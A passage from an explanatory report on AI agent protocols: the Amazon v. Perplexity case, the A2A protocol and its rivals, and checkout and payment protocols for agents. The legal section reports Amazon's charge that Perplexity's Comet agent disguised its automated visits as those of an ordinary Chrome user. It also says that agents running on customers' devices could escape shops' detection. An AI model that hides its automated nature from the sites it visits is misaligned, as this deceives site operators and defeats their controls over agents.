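The savings are also unlikely to bring quick adoption, because shops don't receive them. In Steiner and colleagues' test, an agent that used NLWeb cost $0.42 less per task than one that used ordinary pages, but the AI company or its customer pays for the agent. AI companies thus have more reason to promote structured formats than shops have to build them, which may explain why OpenAI and Google have campaigned for WebMCP. Shops are most likely to adopt a format when their software supplier turns it on for them, as Wix and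 Shopify did with llms.txt.

Ordinary pages work as a fallback only while sites let agents use them. Amazon went to court to keep one out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's own account. The public dispute began in November 2025, and Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order barring the assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued.

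Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon argues that services that buy on a customer's behalf should operate openly, as delivery apps do with restaurants, so that the seller can decide whether to deal with them. It accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's automated visits as those of an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity replies that an assistant acting on a person's instructions has the same permissions as that person, and so doesn't need to identify itself separately. Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on pages where it controls the search results and sells advertising. Perplexity also has a commercial interest in its position, because an assistant that identifies itself is easy to block.

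On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. It sends screenshots of the page in the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it accesses Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason.

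Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than display a page, and noted that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The court did not resolve that argument, but found that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

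The case has gone back to the lower court, and the ruling concerns only a temporary order and two computer crime laws. Amazon can still set terms of service, and it may be able to enforce them as a contract. The ruling does not require Amazon to let Comet through if Amazon can detect the assistant by technical means. The reasoning also depends on where the software runs. An agent that browses from its maker's own servers contacts the shop directly, so its maker could still count as the party gaining access.

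That distinction gives AI companies a reason to run shopping agents on customers' own devices, where an agent's visit looks like any other and a Web Bot Auth signature is optional. Shops that want to tell agents from people would then have to detect them by their behaviour, the subject of *Whose Agent Are You?*, or offer agents something in return for identifying themselves.

The ruling also weakens shops' bargaining position over protocols. If Amazon could legally exclude every agent that used its ordinary pages, it could make any AI company that wanted access to its products use an interface Amazon had designed. An AI company whose agent may legally shop through the website can refuse to use that interface as long as the agent can get past Amazon's technical defences.

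## Agent2Agent and its competitors

A restaurant's agent that calls a wholesaler's MCP server or clicks through its website makes all the decisions itself. If the wholesaler has its own agent, the restaurant's agent can hand over part of the job, such as finding a substitute when plum tomatoes run out. Agent2Agent (A2A) is the best-known protocol for this. Most large software companies support it, but there is little public evidence that agents from different companies use it to deal with each other.

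### How one agent gives work to another

The restaurant's agent first fetches the wholesaler's Agent Card from a fixed address on the wholesaler's website. In shortened form:

```
GET /.well-known/agent-card.json

{"name": "Riverside Wholesale orders",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "ADDRESS", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
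 "skills": [
   {"id": "fill-order",
    "description": "Finds produce, agrees a delivery time, takes orders",
    "tags": ["vegetables", "delivery"]}]}
```

`supportedInterfaces` gives the addresses where the wholesaler's agent accepts messages, in order of preference. A full card also explains how callers must log in, and the wholesaler can sign it so that others can detect changes. The skills are in ordinary English, so the calling agent's model has to judge whether they fit the job, as it does with MCP tools. The agent then sends its request:

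```
POST /message:send
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"message": {"messageId": "m-1",
  "parts": [{"text": "Ten crates of plum tomatoes by noon on Friday"}]}}
```

The wholesaler's agent can answer at once or open a task, whose state the restaurant's agent can look up. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, lists eight states. This order passes through five of them:

| What happens | Task state |
|---|---|
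| The wholesaler's agent accepts the request | SUBMITTED |
| It checks stock and delivery routes | WORKING |
| It has no plum tomatoes left and offers vine tomatoes at 2 pm | INPUT_REQUIRED |
| The restaurant's agent agrees, and the wholesaler's agent goes on | WORKING |
| It needs a login for the restaurant's credit account | AUTH_REQUIRED |
| The restaurant's agent logs in, and the wholesaler's agent books the delivery | WORKING |
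| It sends an order confirmation | COMPLETED |

A task can also end as FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED. Once it has ended, it accepts no more messages. If the restaurant later wants twelve crates, its agent has to open a new task. A shared context number can link the new task to the first.

Some jobs take hours, so the restaurant's agent can check their status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the wholesaler's agent an address for notifications.

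A2A messages can use JSON-RPC, gRPC, or plain HTTP with JSON. An agent needs to support only one of these, so two agents that both follow A2A can still fail to connect.

### The agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers first wrote protocols for communication between agents in the early 1990s, when a US Defense Department programme produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Each KQML message included a word for its purpose, such as `ask-one` or `tell`, and its content could be in any format. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and universities set up in 1996, went further. Its 2002 standard defined the meaning of each of its 22 kinds of message, including `request`, `propose` and `refuse`, in formal logic.

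FIPA's definitions referred to what an agent believed. The wholesaler's agent could send `inform` with the content "14 crates in stock" only if it believed this and didn't think the other agent already had a view on it. But nobody outside the wholesaler could check what its agent believed, so nobody could test whether it followed the standard. The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised this objection in 1998.

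The standard also did not define trade terms such as "crate". Two agents needed a shared formal vocabulary, called an ontology, for vegetables, prices and deliveries, and people had to write one for each trade. Universities used FIPA's language in research, often through a free Java toolkit called JADE, but few businesses had an agent, let alone a reason to let it bargain with an unfamiliar company's agent. A company that wanted orders from other companies' computers could publish an ordinary API instead.

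A2A avoids the problem with beliefs because a task's state describes the work's progress, which both sides can see. Language models have also removed most of the need for ontologies. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, credits A2A with a semantic layer for shared meaning, but most of that meaning is in free text that each agent's model has to interpret. A2A's better design still doesn't give businesses a reason to let their agents deal with agents that belong to strangers.

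### Rivals join A2A

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A with more than 50 partners |
| June 2025 | Google gives A2A to the Linux Foundation |
| July 2025 | Version 0.3 moves the Agent Card to a new address |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
| March 2026 | Version 1.0 |
| August 2026 | A2A moves to the AAIF, which already hosts MCP |

A2A had competitors from the start. VentureBeat's *Google's Agent2Agent interoperability protocol aims to standardize agentic communication* names LangChain's Agent Protocol and AGNTCY, which Cisco, LangChain and others backed. LangChain was also an A2A partner, so it supported three protocols for roughly the same job.

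IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 for BeeAI, its software for building agents. The protocol used ordinary web requests and was fairly similar to A2A. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treated the two as separate protocols in May, but three months later IBM's team stopped developing its own and joined A2A. BeeAI now supports A2A.

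Neutral ownership may have mattered more for A2A than for MCP, which rivals adopted while Anthropic still owned it. When Google gave A2A away, it promised "a level playing field for all contributors and consumers", and IBM joined two months later. But IBM's own protocol was only five months old and had few users to lose. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a company in that position gains little by holding out, so IBM might have joined anyway.

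A2A version 1.0, released on 12 March 2026, broke software written for earlier versions. The Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, lists the changes. For example, an older client looks for the agent's address in a field called `url`, but a 1.0 agent card puts it in `supportedInterfaces`. The state `working` became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, so an older client may not recognise that a task is under way. The official software kits include a mode for communicating with older agents. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 in July, four months after the specification.

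Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) broke the news on 17 August of A2A's move to the foundation that hosts MCP. A2A was already a Linux Foundation project, so its legal home hardly changed, but Jones and Blount expect the maintainers of the two protocols to work through overlaps there in public.

### Supporters and users

Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that A2A had three times as many supporters on its first anniversary as at launch. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds have built-in support, and that companies run A2A in supply chains and financial services. It doesn't give a number of tasks or messages. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) does report usage for MCP, with tool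 calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level.

According to Rijo, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. That share depends on which firms are on the list and on whether "use" means offering support or handling real traffic. This figure and the count of 150 could both be right, because most of A2A's named supporters sell business software or cloud services and wouldn't be on many lists of AI firms. Neither figure measures how much work agents pass to each other.

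Downloads are a little more informative. An audit by the website veda.ng found that developers downloaded MCP's Python kit 328 million times in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, about 23 times as often as A2A's, which had 14 million downloads. The audit also reported 803 downloads of A2A's JavaScript kit, but that figure is not useful because the audit checked a different package name from the one the project uses. A2A's 14 million Python downloads are still more than a third of the number for OpenAI's Python kit for building agents, though some of A2A's downloads probably come from developers installing frameworks that support it.

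Agent Cards are harder to publish by accident. For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026), Lane checked every web host in a large catalogue of companies that offer APIs. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 served a card, or about 3 in 1,000. Fifteen of those cards were at the address that version 0.3 had abandoned, where current clients don't look. Meanwhile, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that the project's GitHub repository had 25,221 stars.

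Lane's best-known result, that only ten of the 65 cards were valid, is less reliable than the count of cards. The check was meant to apply version 1.0, but it treated `supportedInterfaces` as an error and expected a `url`, as in the older design. Some of the cards that failed may therefore be valid, though others had faults under any version, such as a wrongly formatted list of capabilities.

The audit on veda.ng also looked for Agent Cards on 28 of the largest consumer and business sites and found none. A company can publish a text file such as llms.txt and forget about it, but an Agent Card advertises a running agent. Strangers can send that agent requests designed to trick it, and the company pays for the computing each time.

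Neither search could detect agents inside a company's own network. Eon, a cloud data company, describes that kind of use in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. When three specialist agents in its assistant had to become separate programs, Eon connected them through A2A instead of designing its own messages. Eon found that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for someone else to check an answer, but it would choose A2A again. The missing identity matters less to Eon than it would to a wholesaler that has to know who is ordering. A company that runs both agents can change both whenever it likes, so it has the least need for a public standard.

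### Two other designs

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), led by Chinese developers, is for agents that meet on the open internet without a common platform. Gaowei Chang and colleagues set it out in a 2025 white paper. Each agent proves its identity with a decentralised identifier, an address where its owner publishes a cryptographic key, so no company has to vouch for it. Two agents that have never met can then negotiate in plain language how to exchange data. A restaurant's agent might propose sending orders as a list of products, quantities and times, and a wholesaler's agent might ask for a field for substitutes. Each would then write code for the agreed format and reuse it for later orders.

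AI models have become much better at writing such code, so the idea is more practical than it was in 2025. But if every pair of companies agrees on its own format, a bank or auditor that joins later has to learn each one. A2A avoids this problem for task states, which are fixed, but not for the text inside its messages.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) standardises even less than A2A. An order might look like this:

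```
{"format": "text", "subformat": "English",
 "content": "Ten crates of plum tomatoes by noon on Friday",
 "submessages": [
   {"format": "location", "subformat": "text",
    "content": "14 Mill Street", "label": "drop-off"}]}
```

NLIP has no built-in tasks or states. Each side uses an AI model to translate messages into whatever form its own systems need, so the wholesaler can reorganise its order database without breaking anyone's software. But the two models might translate the same word differently. If a crate means 6 kg to the wholesaler and 10 kg to the restaurant, both agents could process the order without an error, and the restaurant would receive 4 kg less per crate than it expected.

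*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) compares NLIP with A2A on a customer support request handled by three agents. On two computers, NLIP took between an eighth and a tenth as long as A2A's official kit to pass messages between the agents. On a third, faster machine, it took about a quarter as long. Most of the difference came from the time A2A spent opening connections. When the software reused open connections, NLIP was 2.75 times as fast as A2A on one machine and 1.27 times as fast on a faster one.

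These times leave out the AI models' work, which usually takes far longer than passing the messages. If a message took 50 milliseconds with A2A and 5 with NLIP, and the model then took three seconds to answer, NLIP would save about 1.5% of the total time. The result mainly shows that A2A's kit opened connections slowly, which its developers can fix without changing the protocol. Two of the people who ran the comparison also helped write the paper that presents NLIP.

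Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, approved NLIP as ECMA-430 in December 2025, three months before A2A reached version 1.0. As their main evidence of adoption, Xing and colleagues cite AG2, a framework with over a million downloads a month, which added NLIP support in April 2026. AG2 also supports A2A, so its downloads are weak evidence of how many people use NLIP. They describe NLIP as a complement to A2A that can carry A2A tasks or translate between agents that use different protocols. The translation would become less useful as more agents adopted A2A.

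### Will governments write their own standards?

The US standards agency NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage trusted adoption of agents and strengthen the country's position in the field. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) describes the initiative's work so far as a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation and a request for comments on their security. Both concern gaps in the existing protocols, such as the missing identity that Eon ran into. NIST is an associate member of the AAIF, which suggests that it would rather build on A2A and MCP than replace them.

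Chinese companies also take part in the international work. Huawei and Alibaba engineers helped propose an IETF group on agent communication in July, and Ant Group is a member of the AAIF. China's standards bodies could still issue a national protocol, and the government could require it in public contracts.

China has tried a separate national standard before. In 2003 it adopted its own wireless security standard, WAPI, and planned to make it compulsory for all Wi-Fi equipment sold there. It shelved the plan in 2004 after US objections, and ISO rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. From about 2009 phone makers sold handsets in China that supported both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi. Supporting two message formats would be even easier for an agent, since it takes only software. A separate Chinese format would therefore probably be more of a nuisance than a barrier.

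Different national rules could do more damage. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, distinguishes technical interoperability between systems from regulatory interoperability between countries' rules. Two agents can have the first without the second. If a country required agents to present an identity that only its own authorities issue, a foreign restaurant's agent could send a valid A2A request and have its task stay in the AUTH_REQUIRED state indefinitely. This kind of split seems more likely than rival message formats, because governments care more about who is responsible for an agent than about how it formats its messages.

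### Agreement ahead of demand

Companies that want a protocol for agents to delegate work have largely converged on A2A. IBM gave up its own design, and the three biggest cloud companies support Google's A2A. They agreed before many businesses had an agent that outsiders could call, which probably made agreement easier because no company had customers to protect. Supporting the protocol also cost large software companies little, so the number of supporters is poor evidence of demand.

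Demand for sellers' own agents may be slow to arrive. Suppose a wholesaler gets 10,000 orders a year from buyers' agents and earns $5 on each. Its MCP server handles 96% of them, and the other 4% fail because they need bargaining over substitutes or delivery times. An agent that completed all 400 of those orders would earn the wholesaler $2,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of running and securing it. A maker of custom kitchens would have a much better reason to publish an agent, because every order needs a discussion.

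MCP could also replace A2A. With the Tasks extension, the wholesaler could expose its agent as a single MCP tool called `ask_sales_agent` and get most of what A2A offers, using a protocol that far more assistants already support. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry body, use MCP as the main route and A2A only for conversational queries.

Like OSI, which lost to TCP/IP, A2A was carefully agreed before it had many users. It is in a better position than OSI was because it has working software and its maintainers can adjust the boundary with MCP within one foundation. If companies start to hire each other's agents in large numbers, they will most likely use A2A, and the breaking changes in version 1.0 will have come early enough to disrupt few users. If they don't, the Agent Card may still remain in use, since Lane found that some companies, including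 the software maker Pydantic, already publish one to advertise an MCP server.

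## Rival protocols for buying and paying through agents

Companies have more at stake in shopping protocols than they did in A2A, because a company whose assistant completes a sale can charge a fee, learn what the customer bought and handle the next purchase. OpenAI and Google back rival checkout protocols, and other companies have designed ways to transfer the money and to prove that the user agreed to the purchase.

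### One purchase in five steps

Suppose the restaurant's agent buys ten crates of plum tomatoes for $240. It has to find the product, fill a cart, prove that the manager approved the purchase, and pay. Two crates arrive crushed, so it also has to return them.

| Step | Agentic Commerce Protocol | UCP | AP2 | x402 | Visa and Mastercard schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tomatoes | Product feeds, since March 2026 | Catalogue search | No | No | No |
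| Fill the cart | Yes, one item at first | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prove the manager agreed | Payment token limited to one shop and amount | Through AP2, if both sides support it | Signed mandates | Signature from the payer's wallet | Checks on the agent and its token |
| Pay | Passes a token to the shop's payment provider | Uses a payment method the shop lists | No | Transfers digital dollars | Charge the card |
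| Return two crates | Shop's own process | Order updates, then shop's own process | Receipt as evidence | No | Card dispute rules |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, competes directly with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google built with the shop software company Shopify and several retailers. Both carry an order from an assistant to a shop. Most of the other protocols can work alongside them. AP2 plugs into UCP, and Visa and Mastercard can handle the payment whichever checkout a shop uses. x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, suits purchases that need no cart, such as a page of data.

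### How the checkout protocols work

Under ACP, the assistant sends the order to the shop's server, which accepts or declines it and charges the customer through its usual payment provider. The payment token works only for one amount at one shop. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) promised that a shop already using Stripe could switch this on with as little as one line of code.

UCP starts with a file on the shop's website, its profile, which lists what the shop can do and which payment methods it takes. The agent's requests point to a profile of its own, and the shop compares the two, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, describes. Suppose the profiles contain these versions:

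| Capability | Wholesaler | Restaurant's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | April and August 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Discounts | August 2026 | April 2026 | Dropped |
| AP2 mandates | Not offered | April 2026 | Dropped |

For each capability, the two sides use the newest version they share, and they drop the capability if they share none. The tomato sale can still go through, but without a discount code or a signed record of the manager's consent. If they have no capabilities in common, the shop reports that as an ordinary answer instead of an error. UCP also guards against false definitions. The name `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` begins with the domain ucp.dev written backwards, and an agent must reject a definition with that name unless it comes from ucp.dev.

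Both protocols have the agent open a checkout session with the shop, adjust it and then complete it, so software that converts between them would have trouble mainly with the payment data.

### How AP2 records the user's consent

A card payment normally shows that somebody had the card details. It doesn't show what the manager told an agent to buy. AP2 adds that evidence in documents called mandates. For the tomato order, following the sample code that Saboo and Overholt (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, give for version 0.1, they might contain:

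```
Intent mandate (the manager's instructions)
  natural_language_description:     "Ten crates of plum tomatoes"
  merchants:                        ["Riverside Wholesale"]
  requires_refundability:           true
  user_cart_confirmation_required:  false
  intent_expiry:                    "2026-12-10T20:00:00Z"

Payment mandate (one purchase)
  payment_mandate_id:               "pm-1"
  payment_details_total:            240.00 USD
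  merchant_agent:                   "Riverside Wholesale"
  user_authorization:               SIGNATURE

Payment receipt
  payment_mandate_id:               "pm-1"
  amount:                           240.00 USD
  payment_status:                   success
```

The manager sets the limits. When the agent has a cart, it writes a payment mandate for that cart and amount. An order within the limits goes through, but the manager must approve a larger one, for example with a fingerprint on a phone, before the mandate is signed. If someone later changes the order from ten crates to forty, the signature no longer matches. The receipt includes the mandate's number, so a bank can trace a disputed payment back to the manager's instructions.

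Saboo and Overholt write that the owner also sets a spending limit, but their sample intent mandate has no field for one, so the agent's own software would apparently have to enforce it. The description is also in plain English, so if the agent orders ten crates of canned plum tomatoes, the signature is valid and the bank has to decide what the manager meant. Asking the manager to confirm every cart would remove most of that doubt, but also much of the convenience.

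### Cards and digital dollars

The card networks want shops and banks to recognise genuine shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to a shop, and Mastercard's Agent Pay issues payment tokens specifically for agents. Both draw on Web Bot Auth, so the networks don't need separate ways of signing requests. The two companies compete for cardholders, but nearly every shop takes both cards and could support both agent schemes too.

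Like Cloudflare's pay per crawl, x402 uses HTTP's status code 402. If the restaurant's agent asks for a market report that costs one cent, the wholesaler's server replies with the price, the digital currency it accepts and an address to pay. The agent signs an order to transfer that amount and repeats its request with the order attached. The server, or a service acting for it, checks the signature, settles the transfer on a blockchain and sends the report. Card processing often costs a shop about 30 cents plus a percentage, so a one-cent sale by card would lose money. But a blockchain transfer has no dispute process, so x402 is a poor way to buy goods that may arrive damaged, such as tomatoes.

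x402 competes most directly with the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026 for payments between programs. Visa then extended it to cards. Neither protocol has won yet, and one storefront in the May survey by the monitoring service UCP Checker offered both through a single UCP profile.

### What became of checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, built on ACP, on 29 September 2025. Americans could buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that only about 12 Shopify merchants ever went live and that OpenAI never built a system for collecting state sales taxes.

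Shoppers also made little use of Instant Checkout. Walmart found that products it sold inside ChatGPT converted at about a third of the rate of products that linked to its website, though the two groups of products may have differed in other ways. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts conversion on the buy button below 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* (2026) found that consumer use stayed low from launch to closure. OpenAI's explanation, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), was that the first version gave merchants too little flexibility.

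ACP survived, but its purpose changed. Retailers now use it to send product data and promotions to ChatGPT, and shoppers usually pay on the retailer's own site. OpenAI named seven large retailers that had connected. Four of them (Target, Wayfair, Best Buy and The Home Depot) had also helped develop UCP or endorsed it.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user reviews the items and total, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed, much as an AP2 mandate does.

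According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept the wallet's payments with their existing systems if they don't block the agent. A shop may therefore need neither ACP nor UCP to sell to ChatGPT's users. The wallet threatens both protocols more than they threaten each other, though for now only US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan can use it.

### How far UCP has spread

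Google announced UCP on 11 January 2026. That day, Target and Walmart turned on checkout in Gemini and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. In May, Google added the buy button to its main search results, with Wayfair as the first retailer.

Since October some US merchants have been able to choose between selling on Google, sending shoppers to their own site with a filled cart, and linking customers' store accounts. Merchants must finish the technical work, fill in a form and wait for Google to select them. Google hasn't disclosed how many merchants it has let in, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*.

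Published counts of shops with UCP differ by a factor of about 200. PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (2026) reports that Originality.ai searched more than 3 million websites in May for the address of a UCP profile and found it on 26. None of the 26 was the main site of a company named in Google's launch announcement. Nine days earlier, UCP Checker's *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) had counted 5,294 shops with valid profiles.

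The search method probably explains the gap. Originality.ai used PublicWWW, which searches the source code of web pages, while a UCP profile is a separate file that a shop's pages need not mention. UCP Checker, which sells testing tools for the protocol, fetches the file itself. Its count is low too, since Shopify has millions of merchants and Lumar's *UCP profile* lists all Shopify stores as having UCP on by default. Shopify stores make up 99% of the shops UCP Checker counts. The count grew 32% in the month to May, which UCP Checker attributes to a faster crawler.

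The 26 sites are still a fair indication of how few companies have built UCP themselves. UCP Checker found 53 valid profiles outside Shopify. Of the 642 shops with custom software it tracked, only 45 had a valid profile. Just one shop out of 5,294 supported AP2.

None of these figures measures orders. UCP Checker's test agents reached a checkout page in 37.9% of about 1,250 sessions, but the company designed the test to expose faults and warns against treating the result as a success rate for real shoppers. The test also used models from last spring. UCPtools (2026), another vendor, scanned 111 domains in April and concluded that effectively none could complete a sale to an agent. In August, Flagship Advisory Partners (2026) found that 4 of 80 companies supported checkout by agents.

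China is far ahead on completed agent payments. By February 2026 Alipay, the payment company linked to Alibaba, had processed 120 million transactions through its AI payment service, mostly for food and drink that people ordered in Alibaba's Qwen app. Two months earlier, Visa had counted only hundreds in its pilots. Alibaba launched its own Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in January with companies it owns or has invested in, so it did not need rivals to agree to it.

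### Control of the customer, the data and the fee

Both ACP and UCP keep the shop as the merchant of record, the legal seller that takes payment and handles refunds. The companies behind the protocols are competing over the rest of the shopping process.

A retailer that sends shoppers to its own site can suggest other products and enrol them in its loyalty programme. Walmart has put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT for this reason. Gap chose to sell directly in Gemini, and its technology chief told CNBC that UCP gave merchants more control than ACP. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) describes the split between the two retailers.

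Checkout fees give AI companies a different interest from merchants. OpenAI charged merchants a small fee for each Instant Checkout sale. Suppose 3,000 shoppers pick a $50 product in a chat, and the shop earns $8 per order before fees. If they all complete their purchases in the chat, a 2% fee would give the AI company $3,000 and reduce the shop's earnings from $24,000 to $21,000.

| Where shoppers pay | Share who buy | Orders | Shop's profit before the fee | AI company's fee |
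|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's website | 3% | 90 | $720 | $0 |
| Inside the chat | 1% | 30 | $240 | $30 |

The AI company earns more from the checkout that produces fewer sales. It can also use its rankings to pressure shops to offer that checkout. OpenAI said in 2025 that Instant Checkout items got no preference in its results, but it listed having Instant Checkout as a factor in ranking sellers of the same product. OpenAI takes no cut from ChatGPT Wallet for now.

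Google earns most of its money from advertising. In *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust*, Forrester expected UCP to become a basis for selling ads. In May, the protocol's council added a field for the click identifiers that Google, Meta and TikTok use to link a sale to an ad. Gillham (2026), in *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption*, suggests that AI companies might charge shops for priority when several offer the same product at the same price. The consultancy Merkle says that a format built around price, stock and delivery favours shops that compete on those things.

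Google's launch of UCP fits the game in which both companies would rather compete to set the standard than share one. OpenAI had published ACP as an open standard three and a half months earlier, so Google could have adopted it, as OpenAI adopted MCP. Winning has become less valuable since Instant Checkout failed, which probably moves the companies towards the game in which both want a shared protocol but each prefers its own.

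Some of their partners already support both protocols. Stripe, which helped write ACP, and Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant uses it, joined UCP's council in April.

Amazon is in a different position because it already has the customers. It joined the same council, and it had agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) argued that the pair might dominate. Yet in November Amazon was still blocking ChatGPT's agents from buying on its site. Its council seat gives it a say in a protocol that would help rivals reach its customers, and Amazon gives up very little by taking part.

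### Can intermediaries make a single winner unnecessary?

Shopify merchants can already sell through ChatGPT, Copilot and Google from one dashboard, whichever protocol each assistant uses. Salesforce's shop software supports both AP2 and ACP. Forrester describes payment companies such as Adyen, PayPal, Stripe and Worldpay as "connectors" that are adding support for both UCP and ACP.

A platform can spread the cost of supporting a second protocol across its merchants. If support costs Shopify $200,000 a year and a million shops benefit, each shop's share is 20 cents. A wholesaler with its own software might pay $10,000 a year. At $5 of profit per order, it would need 2,000 orders a year from customers it couldn't reach any other way to cover that.

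Shops on the big platforms therefore don't need one protocol to win. Shopify's defaults also remove one cause of lasting splits. In the 56K modem market, internet providers gained by choosing a different standard from their neighbours, but shops can't set themselves apart this way when Shopify turns on the same protocols for all of them.

Large independent retailers can probably afford to support both protocols too. Wholesalers with their own software lose the most from having two protocols. They can fall back on their ordinary websites, which browser agents can often use.

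Multi-homing also doesn't guarantee access, because a shop can support every protocol and still have to wait for Google to select it. Multi-homing gives intermediaries a lot of influence too. Nearly all the shops UCP Checker found relied on the same two payment connections, both managed by Shopify. UCP Checker has called these connections a single point of failure. A change at Shopify could affect more shops than a vote of the council.

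### The case for convergence and the case for coexistence

Those who expect convergence mostly point to the support for UCP. *The Merchants are Trying to Tell You*, from the newsletter Prompted, argues that UCP now has the backing a standard needs and that ACP's model of checkout inside a chatbot has not caught on, though it doubts either will matter until customers want to buy this way. UCP Checker sees a council that includes both Stripe and Amazon as a source of pressure to converge.

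PPC Land's *Universal Commerce Protocol could make checkout buttons obsolete* argues that if Shopify's shops offer agents a checkout and a rival platform's shops don't, agents will send buyers to Shopify's shops until the rival catches up. This competitive pressure is weaker than it sounds, because a capable agent can use the rival's web pages. Stronger evidence that UCP will spread is that other industries have started to build on it. European printing associations began work in May on a version for print orders, and North America's main printing association joined them by July (WhatTheyThink's *Google's UCP for Print* (2026)).

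PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants that waiting for one winner may be their biggest mistake, because there probably won't be one. It argues that the protocols are forming layers. Forrester wrote in the spring that the protocols were still competing, with UCP and ACP ahead because Google and OpenAI have such large audiences. The strongest reason for a large retailer to support both is that it can't easily ignore either audience. Seven weeks after its warning, PYMNTS reported that AI companies were working together on shared agent protocols (*AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026)). The two PYMNTS reports are compatible, since rivals can share one layer and compete on another.

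UCP has better prospects than ACP for the cart. ACP has largely moved to product data, and the shop software companies can translate between the two where they still differ. This forecast could be wrong if ChatGPT Wallet catches on and agents fill in ordinary checkout forms.

Visa and Mastercard are better placed than Google or OpenAI to decide which proof of consent counts. They already connect most banks and shops, and they worked with OpenAI on its wallet and endorsed UCP. But they have little reason to require every assistant to record consent in the same format.

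A split between China and the West looks more likely to last. Shoptechblog, a German trade publication, noted in April that European and Asian companies were not part of UCP's council. Alibaba has an assistant, shops and a payment service that work together, so it would gain little from opening them to Gemini or ChatGPT.
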